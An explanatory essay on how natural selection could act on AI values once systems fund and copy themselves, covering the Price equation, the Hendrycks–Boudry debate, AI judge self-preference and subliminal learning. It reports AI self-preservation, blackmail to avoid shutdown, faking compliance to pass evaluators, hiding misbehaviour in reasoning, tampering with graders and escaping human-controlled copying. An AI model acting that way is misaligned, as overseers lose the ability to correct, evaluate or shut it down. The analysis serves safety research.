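# How Autonomous Replication and Control of Resources Would Make AI Values Matter for Reproductive Success

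## What natural selection needs, and what counts as an AI's values

In natural selection, some variants in a population become more common because they survive and reproduce at higher rates than others. Biologists developed the theory to explain living things, but it doesn't require genes, and people have applied it to machines almost since Darwin published it. It can also be applied to AI systems, whose values might affect how widely they spread. People still mostly decide which AI systems to run, copy and train, so a system's tendencies affect its spread only as far as those people notice and care about them. If an AI system earned its own money, rented its own computers and launched its own copies, a tendency to gather resources or resist shutdown could change how many copies it left, whether or not anyone was watching.

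This idea dates back to at least 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants, and that machines will need people for their kind to survive until they develop their own reproductive organs. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1990) expected people to modify the "genomes" of computer-based organisms at first, and thought that control might later pass to the organisms, "creating self-modifying, autonomous tools".

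### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, their differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents' and offspring's contributions to later generations correlate. A population evolves for as long as it meets all three. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he offers two formulations of his own.

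Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so the correlation between parent and offspring can come from genes or culture. They don't require scarcity either. For example, two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. AI systems would therefore undergo selection if one kind multiplied faster than another, even if they weren't competing for a fixed stock of chips.

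*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the conditions for natural selection to AI. Systems can vary in their goals, their models of the world and their ability to plan. Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention, happens when developers customise an earlier version and when one system imitates another. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked last time. Systems also differ in reproduction, since some get more copies and more imitators than others.

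Others are more cautious about the timing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write in *Evolvable AI* (2026) that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution "may soon emerge", and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its announcement of their paper, says that AI systems may soon meet all the criteria for "genuine Darwinian evolution". Some of this disagreement probably comes from how strictly people read the criteria. A loose reading is easy to satisfy. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, yet web browsers raise no concerns about their values. Whether AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions therefore matters less than what the differences in their reproduction depend on.

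A heritable difference can have no effect on reproduction until the environment changes, as a test-tube experiment that Lewontin described shows. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules replicate in a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. One mutant resisted a substance that interferes with RNA synthesis. Without that substance, the mutant and the original both doubled every 1.0 minutes, but with it the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. The claim about AI values is similar: differences in values would start to affect reproduction once AIs became independent of people.

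### What gets copied

It is usually obvious what counts as an individual and its offspring in animals, but not in AI, because people or programs can copy an AI system at several levels, and copying at each level passes on something different.

A *base model* is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training on text and other data. A *fine-tuned version* is the same model after further training, for instance to follow instructions or to turn down certain requests. An *agent* is a model with written instructions, tools and often a memory, such as notes from earlier work. An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system, including its work in progress. Copying only the weights gives the new system everything that training instilled but none of the notes. Moving the instructions and notes to another company's model keeps the stated aims but loses the habits stored in the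 old weights. A complete copy of a running instance would include even a half-finished plan.

An AI system's aims come from several sources. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward), instruction-tuning, system prompts, user prompts and accumulated memories among them. The paper includes an example of a household assistant in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. The legal question is whether to treat these assistants as one agent or eighteen, since a penalty deters only if it falls on the thing whose goals caused the harm. Natural selection depends instead on which differences reappear in the next round of copies. Eighteen assistants with identical weights but separate notes are one variant by their weights and possibly eighteen by their notes.

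Philosophers of biology distinguish a *replicator*, the thing that gets copied, from an *interactor*. *Units and Levels of Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an interactor as something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. For an autonomous agent, the weights and memory files would be the replicators, and the running agent, with its tools and bank balance, would be the interactor. The agent's earnings would pay for copying its weights and memory files.

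Memory also allows a kind of inheritance that animals mostly lack. An agent that learns how to cut its server costs and writes down the method can pass it on to every copy it makes afterward. Farmer and Belin called this kind of evolution Lamarckian, after Lamarck, who believed that giraffes pass on necks lengthened by stretching. They expected it to be much faster than Darwinian evolution.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) define an instance as a fixed amount of computing power, just enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a large system counts as several instances. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year, and the offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle. A *lineage* is a group of instances that share traits inherited through copying or training. These definitions are choices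 of convenience, and a population of agents that copied themselves between training runs would need a much shorter generation.

### Capabilities, dispositions and final goals

A *capability* is something a system can do. An agent that could rent a server, move its weights there and run them has that capability even if it never uses it. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as a tendency for the agent to copy itself when it learns that its operator will replace it. A *final goal* is an outcome a system pursues as an end in itself rather than as a means to something else.

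Agents with the same disposition can easily have different final goals. The agent that copies itself on Sunday night might want to go on existing, or it might equally want to finish a bookkeeping job and have worked out that it can't finish anything after Monday. Arbel and colleagues' resource constraint thesis holds that an agent needs money, energy and above all computing power whatever its goal, since an AI cannot even run without computing power. An observer who sees an agent hoarding server time therefore learns something about its dispositions but almost nothing about its final goal. Similarly, they cite experiments in which AI systems, under the right conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown, but these results don't establish why the systems did so.

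Formal work mostly models behaviour. In Lo and Zhao's model, the heritable trait is the probability that an instance spends part of its resources on a service to people instead of putting everything into its own replication, and the equations don't include motives. Hendrycks, too, uses "selfish" for conduct that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has no malice but makes an ant climb a blade of grass where a grazing animal will eat it. Whether selection could also act on final goals is a harder question.

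An AI system's capabilities affect its reproduction whoever does the copying. People copy systems that work well, and a system that had to pay for its own resources would also need to work well. A change in who controls copying would mainly alter how dispositions, and perhaps final goals, affect reproduction.

### Fitness and the Price equation

*Fitness* is the expected number of copies that an instance or lineage contributes to the next generation. Using the expected number excludes the effects of luck. If a fire in a data centre destroys one of two identical lineages, the surviving lineage was lucky but no fitter. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, excludes luck by defining fitness as an average over the possible outcomes.

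Survival also counts toward fitness. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines an individual's fitness over a period as births minus deaths plus one, so an individual that survives the period has higher fitness than one that had as many offspring but died. Software doesn't age and can run for as long as someone pays for it, so survival could make up a large part of its fitness.

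The *selection coefficient*, s, is one variant's proportional fitness advantage over another per generation. If one lineage has a fitness of 1.3 and another has a fitness of 1.1, then s = 1.3/1.1 − 1, or about 0.18.

To get from fitness to change in a population, biologists use an equation that George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, published in Price (1970), *Selection and Covariance*. In its simple form:

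change in mean z = cov(w, z) / mean w

Here z is each individual's value for the trait, and w is its fitness. The covariance, cov(w, z), is the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if fitness neither rises nor falls overall as the trait increases. Dividing by mean fitness corrects for growth or shrinkage of the whole population.

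A population of 200 AI instances might contain two equally common lineages that differ only in whether they tend to preserve themselves. The trait is scored as 1 for the lineage that has it and 0 for the other, just as *The general version of Hamilton's rule* scores the presence or absence of a gene. If people do all the copying, ignore the trait, and expand both lineages by a factor of 1.2, each grows from 100 instances to 120. The covariance between the trait and reproductive success is zero, and the self-preserving share stays at 0.500.

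Suppose instead that the lineages fund their own copies, and fitness is 1.1 without the trait and 1.3 with it. The average of w times z is 0.65. Mean fitness is still 1.2 and the mean trait value is 0.5, so their product is 0.60. The covariance is the difference, 0.05, and dividing it by 1.2 gives a change of about 0.042. The self-preserving share rises from 0.500 to 0.542 in one generation, which matches a direct count of 130 instances out of 240. If the two fitness values stayed the same, the share would reach about 0.84 after ten generations.

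| Who does the copying | w if z = 0 | w if z = 1 | cov(w, z) | Share with z = 1 after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who ignore the trait | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.500 |
| People who dislike the trait | 1.3 | 1.1 | −0.05 | 0.458 |
| The lineages themselves | 1.1 | 1.3 | +0.05 | 0.542 |

The population grows from 200 to 240 in every row, so the number of running systems alone would not distinguish the rows.

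The simple form assumes that copies have the same trait value as their parents. The full equation adds a second term for transmission, which is the average of w times the change in z between parent and offspring, divided by mean w. For AI this term could be large, because developers can retrain a system between generations. In the self-funded case, if retraining removed the tendency from 10 of the self-preserving lineage's 130 copies, the share would return to 0.500. If it removed the tendency from 13 of them, the share would fall to about 0.488, even though self-preserving systems still made more copies.

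Price pointed out that his equation also covers selection that doesn't involve genetics. If students' chances of passing a course vary with IQ, and the course doesn't change their IQs, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between those who start and those who finish. But Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, true by definition, and predicts nothing until someone supplies the fitness values. He reports that some critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. He replies that a beginner does need to know the aim of the game, which seems fair. Still, nobody can derive a conclusion about AI from the Price equation alone.

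### The central claim in these terms

Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. We can call the first *human-controlled copying*, where people decide which systems to run, copy and train, and the second *autonomous copying*, where a system obtains what it needs and makes copies without human approval.

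Let z be a disposition such as self-preservation. When people control copying, z can covary with fitness only through their decisions, which may respond to z itself or to something correlated with it, such as usefulness. When a system copies itself autonomously, z can affect fitness directly by changing how much the system earns, how long it keeps running and how often it copies itself. The two can then covary even if nobody knows the disposition exists.

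The covariance may not be zero even under human control, since Hendrycks argues that competition among companies already favours selfish traits. Autonomy doesn't guarantee a positive covariance either, because the fitness values of 1.1 and 1.3 are assumptions. Suppose each instance in both lineages launches 0.4 new copies per generation on average, while 30% of ordinary instances and 10% of self-preserving ones stop running. Under the births-and-deaths definition, fitness is then 1.1 for the ordinary lineage and 1.3 for the self-preserving one. But self-preservation presumably means paying for backup servers or losing customers who would rather hire an agent they can switch off. If that cuts the self-preserving lineage's new copies from 0.4 to 0.2 per instance, its fitness also drops to 1.1, and the covariance is zero again even without human control.

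## How values fare while humans decide which systems are copied

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition among developers could lead them to breed selfish AI systems without meaning to. He therefore doubts that people who decide which systems to copy can simply keep the well-behaved ones and drop the rest.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may be a dominant force in AI development. The claim about selfishness comes from biology. Altruism does evolve, for instance among close relatives or between animals that return favours, but he argues that these conditions are unlikely to hold between advanced AI systems and people.

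The premise about natural selection is harder to defend, since companies choose what they build and could choose unselfish systems. Hendrycks answers that competition limits their choice. A company whose AI has written good advertisements for a year will probably stop checking each one. Later it may give the AI vaguer instructions, a bank account and the power to hire people. Companies that refuse to do the same fall behind.

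Hendrycks then compares an agent with the rule "never break the law" to one that must only avoid getting caught. The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected violation is profitable. Other companies copy the more successful design, so the willingness to break the law spreads even if nobody wants a lawbreaking agent. He also expects selfish agents to persuade their overseers to delegate more, which would further weaken human selection.

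The example works best when the company and the agent gain from the same violation. If the agent also hid things from its owner, the owner would have a good reason to replace it.

### The comparison with domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Those conditions apply to dog breeding as much as to the evolution of wolves in the wild. In their view, Hendrycks uses this broad sense of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which variants reproduce. They report that he sets the difference aside in an appendix on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology, but they think it is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

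To describe the difference, they borrow the idea of *Darwinian spaces* from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. He treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places each population in a space with several dimensions. One dimension is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is, or whether small changes in a trait cause small changes in fitness. A population is also more Darwinian if success depends more on individuals' own features and less on accidents. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

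AI development differs somewhat from the central cases of natural selection. Engineers often make large changes at once, and companies borrow from one another, so a new model may inherit features from many lineages. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on the fact that intelligent agents direct the process, an idea the philosopher Daniel Dennett had used to describe changes in human culture. Engineers can predict some effects of a change before they make it, and they also choose which results to keep. The choice of what to keep matters more, because a breeder who keeps only the tame animals will end up with tame animals even if the variation is random.

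Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. AI is domesticated in the same sense, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. But "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", as Boudry and Friederich point out. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would fully control their reproduction.

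Competing companies are less obviously good at choosing which systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer despite economic competition. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers, and legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. However, airliner crashes are easy to notice, and nuclear regulators know which failures to look for, such as a loss of coolant. AI can cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed, and engineers often can't explain its behaviour.

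Boudry and Friederich concede these differences. They reply that plant and animal breeders didn't select blindly, even though for most of history they didn't understand inheritance and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. That seems fair, but while people soon find out that a potato is poisonous, a developer may never discover a disposition that appears only in rare circumstances.

### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

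In their paper on evolvable AI, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, Müller and colleagues agree that breeding differs from evolution in an open ecosystem. Rana and Singh call this distinction useful in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), but want to tie it to measurable thresholds. Müller and colleagues still expect breeders of AI to have trouble keeping control. People bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which have nothing to do with escaping. Developers breed AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets humans control other species. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, adds that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, while selection for intelligence would make AI better at deceiving people.

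In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he condensed into a PNAS commentary, Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't create a drive to escape. Programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for playing strength. The programs now far outplay the best grandmasters but are no harder to control.

Chess is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring a drive for self-preservation. It is weaker evidence about human control, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an agent that writes code and uses the internet has some means of resisting. Müller and colleagues mostly describe what future systems will be able to do, while Boudry describes what they will be disposed to do, so much of their dispute is about different questions. A deliberate escape would require both the ability and the disposition.

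Müller and colleagues also objected that nobody controls AI breeding centrally. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, a platform might later select for engagement, or a criminal for skill at hacking. Boudry answers that medieval farmers and dog breeders had no central programme either. He thinks all AI is less likely to evolve toward one selfish type if many breeders with different tastes are doing the selecting. Someone who breeds AI to keep users hooked is still choosing a trait for human reasons, just as tobacco companies did when they made cigarettes as addictive as they could.

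He seems right about who is doing the selecting, but the variety of breeders may be less reassuring than he suggests, because their tastes can overlap. Nearly every customer wants low prices and quick answers, so a disposition associated with either could become more common in many lineages at once.

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which they call "phenotypic" evaluation, and that this limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. Arithmetic supports them, since a system that fails badly once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 trials without a failure, but would fail about 100 times in ten million uses after release. They also appealed to the precautionary principle and would act on the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion when that range includes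 the collapse of human society.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits, and that precaution has drawbacks too, such as when governments block a useful technology and people lose its benefits. He also denies that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with misleading wing markings leaves more offspring if predators fall for them, whereas he argues that deceiving well does not help a deployed model spread. But developers also test models before release, and if they copy the systems that pass, a system that passes by misleading them will spread further. Boudry has a better argument in his earlier essay, where he notes that AI companies retrain their models when they find deceptive behaviour. Deception therefore lowers fitness when developers detect it, but undetected deception can persist.

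### When a value makes no difference to copying

Companies, customers and regulators all notice whether a system is obedient and helpful, so these qualities affect which systems are copied. According to Boudry, these groups press for them so strongly that some systems have become annoyingly cautious and sycophantic.

A trait is *neutral* if variation in it doesn't affect fitness. Under human control, a value is neutral only if people can't see it and it uses no extra resources. A hidden tendency to look for ways around shutdown wouldn't be neutral if it used much computing time, because customers would find the system slow or expensive and choose another without learning why.

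*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed how a cost can change a trait that nobody is trying to select. The researchers created populations of 20 agents that all ran the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions, then gave them 25 rounds of arithmetic with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it also paid 1 unit for every token, or fragment of text, that it produced. An agent that produced 309 tokens a round, the starting average, lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in the fifth round. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of the most profitable ones.

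Over ten runs, average token use fell to 160 and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Working through a sum takes tokens, so the careful agents tended to go bankrupt, even though nobody had penalised accuracy. The surviving instructions included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In another market, where tokens were free and a wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose to 94%. The agents never learned the payment rules, so they couldn't have planned for them. Not caring whether an answer is right is close to being a value, though accuracy itself isn't one in the usual sense.

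A hidden value can also spread because it tends to occur alongside something that people want. Suppose that fitness depends on a visible trait y in a straight line, w = a + by. Then the covariance in the Price equation becomes:

cov(w, z) = b × cov(y, z)

The hidden trait z has no effect of its own here, but it still spreads if it correlates with y and people reward y.

For example, suppose customers can't detect self-preservation but like agents that persist with difficult jobs. Persistent agents have a fitness of 1.3 and the others 1.1. A self-preserving lineage and an ordinary one start with 100 agents each, of which 70 and 50 respectively are persistent. The self-preserving lineage grows to 124 and the ordinary one to 120, so the share of self-preserving agents rises from 0.500 to 0.508. This increase is about a fifth of the change in the earlier example of lineages that funded their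 own copies, but it would still add up over many generations if the correlation lasted.

Values can spread by luck even when they don't affect which systems are copied. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a condition with no payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round. Each founding agent made up 5% of the population at the start, but by the end the luckiest founder's descendants made up 32% on average.

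### Penalties when evaluation is imperfect

People could try to deal with hidden values by testing for them and restricting the copying of systems that fail. Lo and Zhao model such a policy with four heritable types:

- *Self-directed* systems put all their resources into their own replication.
- *Compliant* systems serve people, which costs them a fraction c of their offspring.
- *Display* systems are self-directed but pay a cost, c_D, to look compliant.
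- *Escape* systems pay a cost, c_E, to replicate through channels that people don't control.

A system that the evaluator judges to be self-directed loses a fraction π of its offspring. The evaluator misjudges self-directed and compliant systems with probability ε, but display and escape systems always avoid the penalty. Compliance, display and escape reduce a system's offspring by fractions c, c_D and c_E. If a system with none of these losses would leave m offspring, then on average the self-directed type leaves m[1 − (1 − ε)π], the compliant type m(1 − c)(1 − επ), the display type m(1 − c_D) and the escape type m(1 − c_E).

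Comparing these expressions gives a lower and an upper limit on the penalty π. Compliance outgrows self-direction only if π is above c / (1 − 2ε + cε), and it outgrows both display and escape only if π is below (k − c) / (ε(1 − c)), where k is the smaller of c_D and c_E.

Lo and Zhao work through a case in which compliance lowers a system's payoff by 0.10, display by 0.15 and escape by 0.20, and the evaluator makes a mistake 10% of the time. Real compliance then wins only for penalties between about 0.123 and 0.556. With a weaker penalty, systems do better by misbehaving and accepting the punishment. Above 0.556, the appearance of compliance wins, because the evaluator sometimes punishes compliant systems by mistake, and a severe enough punishment leaves them worse off than systems that gave up some payoff to be sure of passing.

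| Penalty π | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

The table gives each type's offspring as a multiple of m, with the winner in bold.

These limits depend heavily on the error rate. With the same costs, an evaluator that was wrong only 5% of the time could safely use any penalty above about 0.11, because the upper limit would exceed 1. If it was wrong more than about 27% of the time, no penalty would make compliance win. Penalties would also fail if looking compliant cost less than complying, which seems quite possible for AI. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

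The model also bears on an objection to stories about deceptive AI. Boudry and Friederich argue that a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian account would need deception to build up over many generations without designers responding. In Lo and Zhao's model, display spreads because it passes the test, without systems having to intend anything. But the model assumes that the display type already exists and keeps the evaluator's error rate fixed.

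Selection for display could also be slow. At a penalty of 0.9, the selection coefficient of display over compliance is 0.850/0.819 − 1, or about 0.04. If one system in a hundred were the display type and the rest were compliant, the display type would take about 124 generations to become as common as the compliant type. That is about 31 years even with Lo and Zhao's shortest generation of three months. Developers would have time to improve the test, unless training produced many display systems at once.

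Some evidence suggests that training can do this. Lo and Zhao cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models under strong pressure not to show misbehaviour in their written reasoning learned to hide it and kept misbehaving. They also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity toward understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. Faster adaptation wouldn't correct such mistakes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper, warns that more capable AI may simply arrive sooner at the behaviour a mistaken evaluation favours.

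### A simulation of selection on test results

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates models that each hold a set of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, which is its score on an evaluator's test, and a true value, which is its actual effect on the world. Deceptive beliefs score well but do harm. Models with higher test scores leave more copies, and true value affects copying only as far as it correlates with those scores.

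Eicher ran each setting 50 times. When test scores and true values were uncorrelated, about 35% of the beliefs in the final populations were deceptive, and average true value was close to zero. With a perfect correlation, no deceptive beliefs remained and average true value was 0.398. Average test scores stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 across the whole range of correlations, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could hardly have told these populations apart.

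Selecting more strictly on the scores made populations settle sooner, but deceptive beliefs stayed at about 19% to 21%. Under Lo and Zhao's formulas, too, improving accuracy helps more than increasing severity, because a lower error rate widens the range of useful penalties.

In another version, Eicher drew the beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Some of this increase probably comes from how Eicher counted deceptive beliefs. Any belief with a good score and a negative true value counts as deceptive, and the neutral cluster's average true value was only 0.1, so many beliefs from that cluster may have counted as deceptive from the start.

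Mutation, which randomly swapped some beliefs between generations, helped models do well on the test. Under strict selection, it raised the average test score from 0.698 to 0.962, while average true value remained slightly below zero.

Eicher then tried several ways to improve the evaluation. On its own, updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value by 0.060. Steadily improving the evaluator's ability to recognise good beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores by 0.101, a drop Eicher considers economically destructive. Combining both measures with mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value by 0.122 with almost no change in test scores.

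The simulation included no language models. Its beliefs act independently, and all its evaluators apply the same standards, whereas real developers and customers often disagree about what good behaviour is. Eicher also didn't test the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear whether mutation was necessary for the combined result.

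## When AI systems decide which AI systems are run, copied or trained

Lo and Zhao's evaluator makes mistakes at a fixed rate and has no connection to the systems it tests. But in 2026 the evaluator is often another AI system, and it may share training data, habits or even weights with the system it evaluates. AI systems also help decide which models are given tasks and what new models are trained on. People still own the computers and can switch them off, so this stage falls between human-controlled and autonomous copying.

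If AI systems decide which AI systems are run, copied or trained, and their preferences differ from people's, a disposition they favour could spread even though no person chose it. Otherwise, delegating the choice to them would only make selection faster.

### Which model or agent gets a task

Many AI services offer several models and use a program called a *router* to choose which one answers each request. The router receives the request and usually has some information about each model's price and strengths. An agent with a large job can also start *sub-agents*, other agents that each handle part of it. It writes their instructions, reads their results and decides whether to use the same sub-agents again. A model that gets more requests needs more running copies, so these choices change the number of copies almost immediately.

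Nobody could approve every such choice by hand, so people set limits instead, such as which models are on the list and how much an agent can spend on helpers. They can remove a model from the list, but they would first have to notice that it was getting more work than it should.

An agent that hires helpers or buys services may have to rely mostly on written descriptions. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested in *AI–AI bias* whether the writing itself affects such choices. They gave language models pairs of descriptions of comparable items, one written by a person and one by a model. On average, the models chose the AI-written description more often than people did.

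The 2024 preprint *AI AI Bias* describes an early version of the experiment, which used 109 products from an online shop and 100 scientific papers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote new product descriptions and abstracts, and various models then recommended one item from each human-AI pair. GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions over the human ones about 88% of the time, while research assistants who didn't know who had written them chose GPT-4's 28% of the time. The gap was much smaller for abstracts, at 77% for GPT-4 and 60% for the assistants, so GPT-4 may just have written better abstracts. The human comparison was also small, and the assistants weren't real customers.

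Models with this bias don't seem to favour their own kind in particular. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 95% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 chose GPT-3.5's descriptions only 55% to 62% of the time. An agent with this bias would favour anyone who used a good model to write their pitch, including people. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) notes that language models already work on both sides of decisions such as hiring. When one AI system applies for work and another reviews the application, the applicant's skill at describing itself could matter as much as its ability to do the job.

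### Which answer an AI judge scores higher

An *AI judge* is a language model that scores or ranks the output of other models. Its input is usually a question, some unlabelled answers and perhaps a list of criteria. Developers use its scores to compare models and to reward them in training, so a judge can influence which model people choose and how the next one behaves.

Researchers have delegated a lot of the work of evaluating AI models to other AI models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, say that having people review thousands of medical cases across many models would take too much time and money. They cite a review that found OpenAI's models to be the most popular judges in medical benchmarking. People still pick the judge and write the criteria, and they can spot-check or ignore its verdicts.

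AI judges may favour their own answers (*self-preference*). In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. All three tended to favour their own summaries, and GPT-4 could distinguish its summaries from those written by other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own writing. Self-preference rose and fell with this ability, which suggested that the models preferred their own summaries because they recognised them.

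A good model might prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with maths, factual and coding questions that have right answers. When only one of two maths answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

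That 86% may have little to do with authorship, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge's votes changed. Across reruns of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained in other cases. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had favoured its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time on one set of open-ended questions, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten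 judges after controlling for quality.

Ansari and colleagues accounted for answer quality differently and tested newer models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If a model ranked its own answer second and the others ranked it fifth on average, its bias was three places.

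All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the criteria made almost no difference. Showing the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

Counting how often a model ranked its own answer above competing answers would have been a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly, and its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above 18.8% of competing answers, which was still slightly higher than the other judges ranked it.

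The most likely explanation is that a model writes the kind of answer it rates highly, then applies the same standard when it judges. It wouldn't need to recognise its own work to favour it, and it would presumably favour similar models too. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports an average bias of 1.27 places toward answers from the two models made by the judge's own company, although that average includes each judge's own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several other studies in which judges favoured models that were from their own family or behaved like them.

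It's also possible that GPT-5.6 Sol was right about its answers and the other seven judges were wrong. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with doctors' rankings, so their results show that judges favour their own answers more than other judges do, but not which judges are mistaken. If a judge is mistaken, its favourites gain an undeserved advantage whether the cause is self-recognition or shared taste.

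### Which data trains the next model

Developers increasingly use one model's output to train another. A model may write the training examples, filter them, or grade the new model's attempts. It processes the examples individually, while the developers look at samples and summary statistics. The developers can throw out a dataset or retrain the new model, but only if they find something wrong.

A dataset can carry a trait that nobody would find by reading the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. Broad misalignment, a general tendency toward harmful behaviour, could spread in the same way.

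This *subliminal learning* happens only when teacher and student share the same base model, according to an earlier summary of the work, *Subliminal Learning*. A trait could therefore pass between fine-tuned versions of one model but not to a competitor's model, and probably not to a successor that the same company trained from scratch. This process makes hidden traits more heritable within a lineage. A developer that generates training data with an older version of the model it is about to train, which seems a natural thing to do, creates the conditions for subliminal learning.

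It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. According to Nature Asia, the researchers caution that they tested simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees, and that the mechanism is unknown. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, developers might avoid the problem by training all the weights. But Cloud and colleagues got some of their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of how it works.

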